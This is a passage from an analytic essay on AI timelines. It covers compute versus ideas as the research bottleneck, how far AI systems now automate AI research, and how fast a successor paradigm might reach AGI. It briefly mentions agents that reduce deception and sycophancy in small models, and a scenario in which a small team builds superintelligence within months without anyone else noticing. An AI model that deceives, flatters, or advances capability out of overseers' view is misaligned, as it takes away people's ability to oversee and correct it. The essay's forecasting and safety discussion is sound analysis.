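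By this account, progress in methods would slow if compute stopped growing. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP improved only 155-fold from 2017 to 2025, compared with 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer. But past progress would also be a poor guide to the next set of ideas, which could bring much larger gains. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* similarly argued that if two changes of slope produced nearly all the progress, nobody can predict the effect of a third.

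### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Economists treat research as a production process with two inputs, labour and compute, and ask how easily one can replace the other. A standard formula is

F = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where F is effective research effort, K is compute for research, L is labour and γ sets the weight of compute. The key number is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is high, clever researchers can get by with few chips, for example by designing smaller experiments that answer the same question. If σ is low, somebody eventually has to run the big experiment, and more thinking doesn't help. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ).

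The table shows how much effective effort rises if labour grows while compute stays fixed and the two have equal weight.

| σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.83 | 2.8-fold | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6-fold | 35-fold | No limit |

Most of this debate concerns automated researchers, which would greatly increase the supply of labour. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) illustrates the case for a bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) of 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With equal weights, the formula treats compute and labour symmetrically. If σ is 0.5, unlimited compute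 would only double the research effort of a fixed number of people, just as unlimited labour would only double it with fixed compute. A low elasticity by itself therefore means only that the scarcer input will hold back the other, whether that input is compute or labour.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated it as the percentage increase in a company's compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. This increase is larger when the company can easily substitute one for the other. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought much more of it per person. The resulting estimate of 2.58 suggests that chips and people are good substitutes.

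Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate on the assumption that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the best current models, rather than on the total amount of compute. The cost of those experiments rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. With compute measured this way, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones.

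Even without this conflict, the data would be too weak to settle much. There are 27 observations, one for each company and year. PitchBook's headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and similar sources. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. Josh You estimated that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't by itself bias the estimate of σ, but any change in the ratio over the decade would.

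The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. With an adjusted price, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, which is hard to accept because their model treats 1 as the point where substitutes become complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls the earlier findings "inconclusive".

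A deeper problem with applying the formula to a new paradigm is that it assumes effort turns smoothly into progress. That assumption may be fair for thousands of small improvements to LLMs, but the formula can't represent a field in which everyone works hard without making progress until one person has the right idea.

### Three positions

Some people think that progress depends mainly on compute, and that new ideas follow once there is enough of it. Deep learning fits this view best, since its main ideas were around for decades before chips were fast enough to make them work. The Chinchilla correction fits too, because Byrnes notes that the mistake it fixed made little difference until training runs became enormous, and that finding the mistake required many expensive runs. On this view, researchers will find a successor to large language models when chips make it worth finding, and slower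 growth in compute around 2030 would delay the search along with the rest of AI progress.

But the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2017, or about 260,000-fold in nine years, without producing a replacement for the transformer. The transformer may simply be the best method at every scale so far. In that case, the next improvement in slope could need another hundred or a million times more compute, and we can't tell from the theory which.

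Byrnes takes the opposite view, that we already have enough computing power but need a new idea. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, so if a brain-like algorithm learns as efficiently as a brain, chips haven't been the obstacle for at least six years. On this view, whether spending on data centres grows or levels off would make little difference to how soon someone discovers the algorithm.

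However, an algorithm that is cheap to run may still be expensive to find. If researchers had to test 10,000 variants, each with a full human lifetime of computation, at $310,000 to $625,000 a run, the search would cost $3.1 billion to $6.3 billion. Shorter trials would be far cheaper, but they would work only if the right variant stood out early. It might not, because performance curves can cross, with a variant that trails at first overtaking the others after more computation.

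The remaining position is that compute and ideas take turns limiting progress. The three recent paradigm changes support it fairly well. Deep learning needed better hardware, but the transformer did not, since Google already had far more compute than the first version used. The transformer then made it worthwhile for labs to use far more compute, and the large models they built made reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning workable. Patel and Han similarly describe much of the less famous work on models as removing whatever stopped labs from using their next batch of chips.

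This third view is the most convincing account of the past, though it rests on only three cases. It also makes the weakest prediction, because it doesn't specify whether computing power or ideas are the constraint now. The answer probably differs between the possible successors. A better network for predicting text may well exist already but not have been tested at a large enough scale. Nobody has yet spent as much compute on a training run for JEPA or any other world model as was spent on GPT-4, so a lack of compute could still explain their modest results. Nobody yet has the idea needed for the cortex-like algorithm, or for any system meant to learn for years without forgetting. Ideas are more likely to be the obstacle if LLM scaling stops because the models lack an ability than if it stops because returns are poor.

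### What evidence would separate them?

A key question, according to Josephson's Epoch AI essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether the most important improvements show up in small models. Researchers could test this on past improvements, starting with Barnett's list of 36 that leading developers adopted. They could retest each one, and a similar number of ideas that the developers tried and rejected, at around 10¹⁹ FLOP with hundreds of combinations of settings. If these small tests picked out most of the adopted improvements, a shortage of large experiments would be a poor explanation for not having found a successor. If they did no better than chance, the case that computing power holds progress back would be much stronger. The rejected ideas would be hard to find because labs rarely publish them.

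*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) proposes that labs give their researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. If teams with ten times the compute produced many more ideas that still worked in frontier models, compute would be a real constraint, and the size of the effect would give a far better estimate of σ than wages and headcounts do. The trial would provide evidence about a successor to LLMs only if it included teams working on other approaches, and it might need to run for several years.

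The labs' accounts would provide evidence that is easier to gather. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide their R&D spending between people, experiments and running AI models for research, and how each has changed over time. Those figures would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's work, but they would still mostly describe how LLMs are improved.

Chinese labs offer a rough natural experiment because they have far less compute than the leading American labs. If they keep inventing methods that American labs adopt, then new ideas don't depend closely on having the most chips. If they mainly catch up, that would suggest new ideas do depend on chips, though it would be hard to separate the effect of having fewer chips from the effect of copying.

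The clearest evidence on whether compute or ideas held progress back would come from the successor to large language models. Once it exists, researchers can work out how much compute its first convincing result needed and when a lab first had that much. If it needed less than the 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP that Google used for a translation system in 2016, Google had enough compute to produce it then and lacked only the idea.

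## Could AI systems find the next paradigm themselves?

If LLM scaling stops short of AGI, the models' owners will still be able to run a great many copies of them. A model that can't run a company or learn a job over several months might be able to read the literature on learning algorithms, propose a new one, write the code and test it. If so, a plateau in LLMs wouldn't necessarily mean a long delay before the next paradigm, because the existing models could do much of the work of finding it.

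In the invented example given earlier to illustrate delays, scaling reaches its limit in 2030, the search for a new paradigm starts that year and takes six years, and AGI arrives in 2041. If LLMs made the search three times as fast, it would take two years and AGI would arrive in 2037, even if LLMs didn't speed up anything after the search.

How much AI systems could help find the next paradigm depends on why scaling stopped. If text or money ran short, the models might already be excellent researchers. But if scaling stopped because it couldn't give models a particular ability, they might need that ability to find a replacement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers a version of this second case, in which scaling can't supply the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and further progress needs a new idea such as a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic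 thinks this unlikely because every ability it can measure is still improving. The missing ability could also be one that research doesn't require, such as remembering things from one day to the next, which a model can lack and still have good ideas.

### How much AI research do AI systems already do?

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. Another AI system judged how often the agents succeeded, and over half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

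A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The heaviest users' work with the agents cost as much as $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). All the percentages cover tasks that researchers chose to give the agents, so they could rise because the agents improved or because people learned which tasks to give them.

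Anthropic tries to measure AI's share of the work directly. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

The best outside evidence comes from METR. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main public measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since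 October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

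Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise the old rate of progress. Only Anthropic's unreleased models show clearly that the acceleration has continued. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, done without much help from the AI models of the time. So people caused the most visible jump of the year, and most of the evidence that AI has since taken over as the cause is not public.

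*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than twice the research labour. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods add another threefold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. Doubling that pace means growing 144-fold a year. If compute still contributes only fourfold, methods have to contribute 36-fold, which is 3.3 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if compute and labour matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12-fold.

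The estimate would be even higher if compute were harder to replace with labour. It covers labour spent improving LLMs. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they had seen "signs of life".

### Improving a method that already exists

Agents do best when somebody has set the goal and a computer can score every attempt. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small neural network. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

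The same holds for research with a less mechanical goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

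In another project, which Anthropic published in April, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the stronger model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But, as often happens with small tests, the result didn't carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

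Some of the faults holding back possible successors to LLMs are easy to measure, such as a model forgetting old tasks when it learns a new one, or a JEPA failing because the background has changed colour. AI agents might fix such faults well enough to make an existing candidate competitive without a new idea.

AI systems could also retest old ideas, in case the next paradigm is already among them. Testing 1,000 neglected methods, with 256 combinations of settings for each and 10²⁰ FLOP per run, would cost $27 million to $53 million in compute at the chip prices used earlier. That is well under 1% of what Anthropic spent on R&D computing in the first half of 2026. Until recently, the obstacle was labour. If a researcher needed two weeks to program each method, the project would take about 40 person-years of dull work, most of it on methods that fail. Agents could now do this work, though they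 would still miss any method that looks bad at 10²⁰ FLOP but good at 10²⁵.

### Conceiving a new one

There is much less evidence that AI systems can come up with a new approach, or recognise one. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

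A harness can partly correct the models' tendency to stick with a first attempt if it starts many agents and makes them try different things. Reusing existing ideas is a more serious weakness in a search for a new paradigm. Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias is also more serious, because a search that generates thousands of ideas needs a good judge, and a biased one would keep the wrong ideas.

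*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgement more directly, by having models pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang's rerun of the test in November, reported that two newer models scored close to 50% and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, guessing would give a score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so the original 60% is barely distinguishable from chance.

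A small difference in judgement matters a great deal when agents can write far more proposals than a lab can test. Suppose that agents write 1,000 proposals and the lab can test 100 at scale. Picking at random gives a 10% chance of including the best one. If the quality of the proposals and the errors in judging them both follow bell curves, a judge who picks the better of two proposals 60% of the time has a nearly 40% chance of including the best one, and a judge who does so 77% of the time has a chance of about 95%. For now, it would make sense for agents to write the proposals and people to choose among them, though this would not scale from a thousand proposals to a million.

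The experts may also be wrong about the ideas that matter most. In 2012, computer vision experts rejected a paper from LeCun's group for using neural networks, and a model that agreed perfectly with them would have rejected it too.

Anthropic has more encouraging results on smaller decisions. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. The scores show improvement within six months on something close to everyday research judgement, but they don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic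 picked moments where the researcher had gone wrong.

It is unknown whether this extends to choosing a whole research direction, partly because researchers rarely ask AI systems to choose one. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a very small fraction in August.

### What do the mathematical discoveries show?

In 2026, LLMs solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which is evidence that they can do more than recombine what people already know. OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of agent time if they all ran throughout. Its originality is disputed. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies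 having seen it.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is closer to the search for a new paradigm, because it required finding an algorithm. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero, and many other results in computer science assumed it. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms for which the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm with no human input.

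An AI system has found a kind of algorithm that specialists had assumed for decades did not exist. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. This is a good example of Byrnes's argument in *Foom & Doom 1* that an idea can be elegant in hindsight and still take a long time to find.

His example was the Riemann hypothesis. He imagined the objection that companies would have solved it if they had spent billions on it, as they have on AI, and answered that they might have, but not necessarily. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026. The problem did go unsolved for 167 years, so the proof doesn't refute his argument, but the example is no longer a reason to expect a long wait once capable AI systems join the search.

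Mathematics, however, suits these systems unusually well. Agents working on the Riemann hypothesis had an exact statement to prove, and software can check each line of a formal proof, even if the proof looks strange. Researchers have no exact statement of "learns the way people do", so they would have to use a set of tests instead, and a system can pass tests for the wrong reasons. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's puzzle scores, for example, seemed to support brain-like design until an ordinary transformer nearly matched them.

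Unlike an open conjecture, the search for a learning algorithm is known to have a solution, because the brain is one. A computer can also score a learning algorithm by running it. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues at Google started with empty programs, made random changes using basic mathematical operations, and kept the programs that learned best. The search produced small neural networks trained with backpropagation, which took people decades to develop, even though neither was built into the search. But the tasks were tiny, and the best programs used techniques that researchers already knew.

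Byrnes's own estimates suggest that such a search would be affordable. He expects a brain-like AGI to need a thousandth of the compute that LLMs used in 2022. A thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4 that year is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost $21,000 to $42,000 a run. Testing 10,000 candidates would cost $210 million to $420 million, which Anthropic spends on R&D computing in four to eight days. If he is right about the compute, the algorithm would be unusually easy to check, and AI agents perform best on problems whose solutions are easy to check.

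The difficulty is finding 10,000 candidates worth testing. Byrnes expects the right approach to seem irrelevant until shortly before it works, so the scores might provide almost no guidance for a search. A learning algorithm with four of its five essential parts may not learn at all, whereas a proof can be built and checked one lemma at a time.

In another of Byrnes's examples, researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Much of that achievement was finding the right way to pose the question. None of the mathematical successes listed here has matched that, because the AI systems were given problems that had already been posed.

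### Are LLMs just another research tool?

Byrnes accepts that LLMs will probably help to find the next paradigm, but as tools like Google and PyTorch (a library for building neural networks). He doesn't expect LLMs to find it by themselves.

Unlike a search engine, AI systems can design an experiment, run it and decide what to try next. If Cotra's estimate is about right, AI now lets each researcher at Anthropic do the equivalent of ten days' work in a day. It is hard to think of an earlier tool that sped up a whole field this much within two years. Anthropic also says that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well.

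But this reply is mainly about the work between big ideas, and Byrnes is talking about the big idea. His view is compatible with a tenfold gain in everything except the thinking that matters. If AI can't speed up a share *s* of the search, and makes the rest *k* times as fast, the whole search becomes

1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. The table applies this to the six-year search in the earlier example.

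| Share of the search that AI can't speed up | Length if AI does the rest ten times as fast | Length if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 5.5 years | 5.4 years |

The share probably differs a lot between the candidates. For new network designs and continual learning, most of the remaining work is building and testing, so the top row is a reasonable guess. For a cortex-like algorithm, where nobody knows what to build, the bottom row is closer to Byrnes's view. The 3-SAT results make that row less plausible than when he wrote, because AI systems have now produced at least one important algorithmic idea, but the TASTE results are the best reason to keep considering it.

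Byrnes's second answer is that he isn't sure it matters to him who finds the new paradigm, since he is mainly worried about what happens afterwards. But who finds it could affect the timing. Human researchers might spend a year or more trying to revive a stalled method they had built their careers on, while a lab could move its AI agents to something else within a day if its managers were willing.

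## How long would it take from the first useful results to AGI?

Suppose people or AI systems have found a successor to LLMs, and it has begun to do something valuable that LLMs can't. Forecasts of the time from then to AGI range from days to many years. Much of the debate is about superintelligence, AI that works things out far better and faster than people in almost every field. AGI comes before superintelligence, so anyone who expects superintelligence within two years of the first useful results must expect AGI even sooner.

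### Byrnes's case for a very short wait

Byrnes gives the shortest estimate. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he builds on his argument that AGI needs a fairly simple, cortex-like learning algorithm. He expects a system with such an algorithm to learn each job for itself, so its developers could skip most of the work of adapting LLMs to particular uses.

Byrnes next argues that imitation made LLMs useful early, and that a brain-like system would learn differently. Someone who hears a remark they don't understand usually asks about it, whereas an LLM in training learns to make the same remark in the same context. He also mentions that children created Nicaraguan Sign Language without growing up with a grammatical language to copy. An LLM that had never seen grammatical text would not invent grammar.

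A system that doesn't learn by imitation has to build its abilities from scratch. Now that LLMs exist, it will look like a niche research topic until it can use language and do intellectual work that they can't. Byrnes thinks that anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would have stopped it before that point, so very little work would remain once it was useful. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of calendar time. At the low end, a single training run would take the system from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent, perhaps within a week.

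Byrnes contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which LLMs lead to superintelligence. He reads the scenario as requiring millions of person-years for the same stretch, tens of thousands of times his own upper limit. His upper limits of 30 person-years and two years are consistent, since a team of 15 would do 30 person-years of work in two years.

Byrnes thinks one consumer graphics card could train such a system from scratch, but perhaps only over many months. He expects researchers to use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At 40% of their peak speed, ten H100s perform about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in two weeks, a sixtieth of the rough estimate of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for a human lifetime. If that estimate is right, a two-week run needs about 620 H100s. That is very few for a lab, though too many for someone working at home, so Byrnes could have underestimated the compute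 by a factor of 60 without much effect on the timing.

Byrnes's estimate of two years is short partly because he starts counting only when the method does impressive intellectual work. He treats the earlier years of work on toy models and robots as part of the search. Someone who started counting at the first clear success on a robot task could accept all of his reasoning and still give a much longer estimate.

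### The reply: worse versions come first

In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, expects the first working version of any new method to be inefficient. It might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. Reaching the brain's efficiency would then take a lot of research. He therefore expects someone with a very large computing cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. He repeated part of this argument in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025).

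He doesn't think a new paradigm would develop quickly just because its core is simple. The core of a modern LLM would fit into a 30-page guide, yet it took many years to get from the early versions to today's.

He also expects developers to combine the new method with what they already have. They could attach it to an LLM, or train it on a huge amount of human data even though brains don't learn that way. Either would produce useful results earlier and at a lower level of ability, so progress from there to AGI would take longer and be more gradual.

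Byrnes answers that imitation would interfere with learning. He argues that a person would learn less if a device in their head made them repeat whatever they heard. A hybrid that did no better than an LLM would also leave his estimate unchanged, because the period he is estimating would not have begun. The history of Go is evidence against his claim about imitation. AlphaGo Master first learned from human games, then improved by playing itself and beat the strongest professionals 60–0, so starting with imitation didn't hold it at the human level.

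Another commenter points out that each small step in evolution has to be useful. The brain's algorithm may therefore consist of, say, 20 innovations, and a developer who had found half of them might have an AGI that was very expensive to run, or one no better than an unskilled worker. A third commenter replies that this depends on the order of discovery. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could have the same problem. Researchers who instead tinker with learning algorithms until something improves would see results along the way, and AI researchers mostly work this way.

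Greenblatt put the chance of the extreme version at about 3%. In that version, a small team with fewer than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

### What Go shows

Byrnes compares his brain-like system to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing itself. He says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better than any human. DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero passed the leading chess program after four hours of training, and after 30 hours passed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

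Greenblatt quantified that last stretch using the learning curve of an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero. Go players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. By his reading, the program reached 2,400 points after 15 hours of training, about the level of the 1,000th best human, and 4,000 after 40 hours, a little above the best human. If Go players' abilities follow a bell curve, it gained about 1.9 standard deviations from 2.7 times as much training, or roughly four standard deviations per tenfold increase in training. He widens this to between two and four because comparing two moments in one run can make progress look too fast.

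He then asks how much more compute it takes to get from a skilled human, two standard deviations above the median player, to strongly superhuman play at 7.5. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *r* standard deviations, the answer is

10^(5.5/r)

which is 24 times for *r* = 4 and about 560 times for *r* = 2. Greenblatt's own range is 30 to 300 times.

The hourly ratings come from a chart, but other figures support them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake the version that beat Lee Sedol. It rates that version at 3,739 points, and the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days* puts the best human, Ke Jie, at about 3,700. So AlphaGo Zero did pass the best humans at roughly the time Greenblatt says.

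Results in the same paper provide a check on Greenblatt's range of 30 to 300 times the compute. The short run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. A second run lasted 40 days, produced 29 million games and used a network twice as deep, so each game probably took about twice as much compute. The second run therefore used around 12 times the compute of the whole short run, and 57 times that of its first 15 hours. It reached 5,185 points, a level against which Ke Jie could expect to win about one game in 5,000. Some of that strength came from a longer thinking time in the final tests. Still, the 57-fold increase in compute from strong human play to play far beyond any human's is well within Greenblatt's range.

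Go is an unusually easy case, however, because the rules are exact and a program can easily play millions of games. For AI in general, Greenblatt, in a post for Redwood Research, expects a tenfold increase in effective compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations, along with more and faster copies. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times as much effective compute.

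Nobody knows how wide the gap between a successor's first useful results and AGI will be. If it were the same as in Greenblatt's example, the wait would depend mostly on how much compute the first results had needed. The table shows how long a site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of peak speed, would take to supply the rest of the compute.

| Compute behind the first useful results | 30 times as much | 300 times as much | 38,000 times as much |
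|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²¹ FLOP (ten H100s for two weeks) | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 5 days |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP (a human lifetime) | 6 hours | 2 days | 10 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 weeks | 2 years | 280 years |

If Byrnes is right about how much compute is needed, the supply of chips would hardly delay AGI, whichever figure for the returns is correct. If the first useful system takes 10²⁶ FLOP, as Greenblatt's argument suggests it might, developers would have to wait for better algorithms and more chips. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a 38,000-fold increase takes a little over four years.

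Go also gives some idea of the research needed. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, and DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero paper two years later. If the paper's 17 authors had all worked on nothing else during those two years, the research would have taken 34 person-years. Both figures are close to Byrnes's upper limits, though the research covered only one game.

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) later cut the computation needed by a factor of 50. After 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, his program overtook a leading one that had used thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Superhuman Go therefore arrived first on a huge cluster and needed far less computation afterwards, as Greenblatt expects of AGI. But the paper has one author, which supports Byrnes's view that a good method can improve a great deal with very little labour.

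Progress in games looks much slower over a longer period. AI Impacts found that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and that chess programs took about 49 (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). Scott Alexander once argued that AI would pass quickly through the human range, and *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* describes how these histories changed his mind.

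But those decades span several different methods. Byrnes compares LLMs to the older Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt replies that, on this comparison, LLMs would already be doing much of people's work before the new method overtook them, and that overtaking them would take a year or two and vast computing resources. That would still be fast, but far from the scenario of a brain in a basement.

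Progress within one paradigm is the better guide to how long AGI would take once a new method arrives. About two years passed between AlphaGo's first win over a professional and AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts (2020) found that computers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in image recognition. LLMs have taken longer. More than six years after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they still aren't AGI.

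### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds an AI system with enormous effects, someone will have built a slightly worse one with slightly smaller effects. Under his test, quoted in *Foom & Doom 1*, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than 20 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. Christiano expects several years of about 19% annual growth before any year of 100% growth. Byrnes, by contrast, expects superintelligence to arrive in a world that looks much like today's.

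Christiano's argument also applies to AlphaZero's few hours of training. The important comparison is between the trained program and the best one anyone could have trained six months earlier, even though a program can go from hopeless to superhuman within one run. AlphaGo Master had already beaten the top professionals by the time AlphaGo Zero appeared.

He also answers the point that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. He argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so nothing had gradually improved those abilities. AI developers, by contrast, work on usefulness the whole time.

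A related objection draws on Christiano's view that developers would use AI's advantages over people, such as speed, size and the ability to run many copies, early on to make up for its weaknesses. LLMs do fit that description. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff would then need some other bottleneck, and he can't think of one that would let a system do impressive things but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work.

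Greenblatt suggests that computational efficiency could limit how quickly the first useful results lead to AGI. The need for experience could also slow progress, since a system that learns to run projects by running them has to wait for the results. Byrnes would presumably answer that the system could read about other people's projects and run thousands of its own at once. That would help much more in software than in medicine or construction.

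Christiano's argument is strongest when many groups are trying to build the same thing, because then somebody nearly always has a slightly worse version. This has been true of LLMs since about 2021. It would be much less true of a brain-like algorithm that one small team was working on. The improvements leading up to AGI could then happen within months, without anyone else noticing.

### Sudden jumps in older technologies

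The research group AI Impacts studied how common sudden jumps are in the history of technology. It measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress on some measure, such as the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Another 53 events were smaller or less clear. Of the 38 trends studied, 32% had at least one large, clear jump.

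That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. AI Impacts (2015), the project's main page, calls the result a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author assumes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8%.

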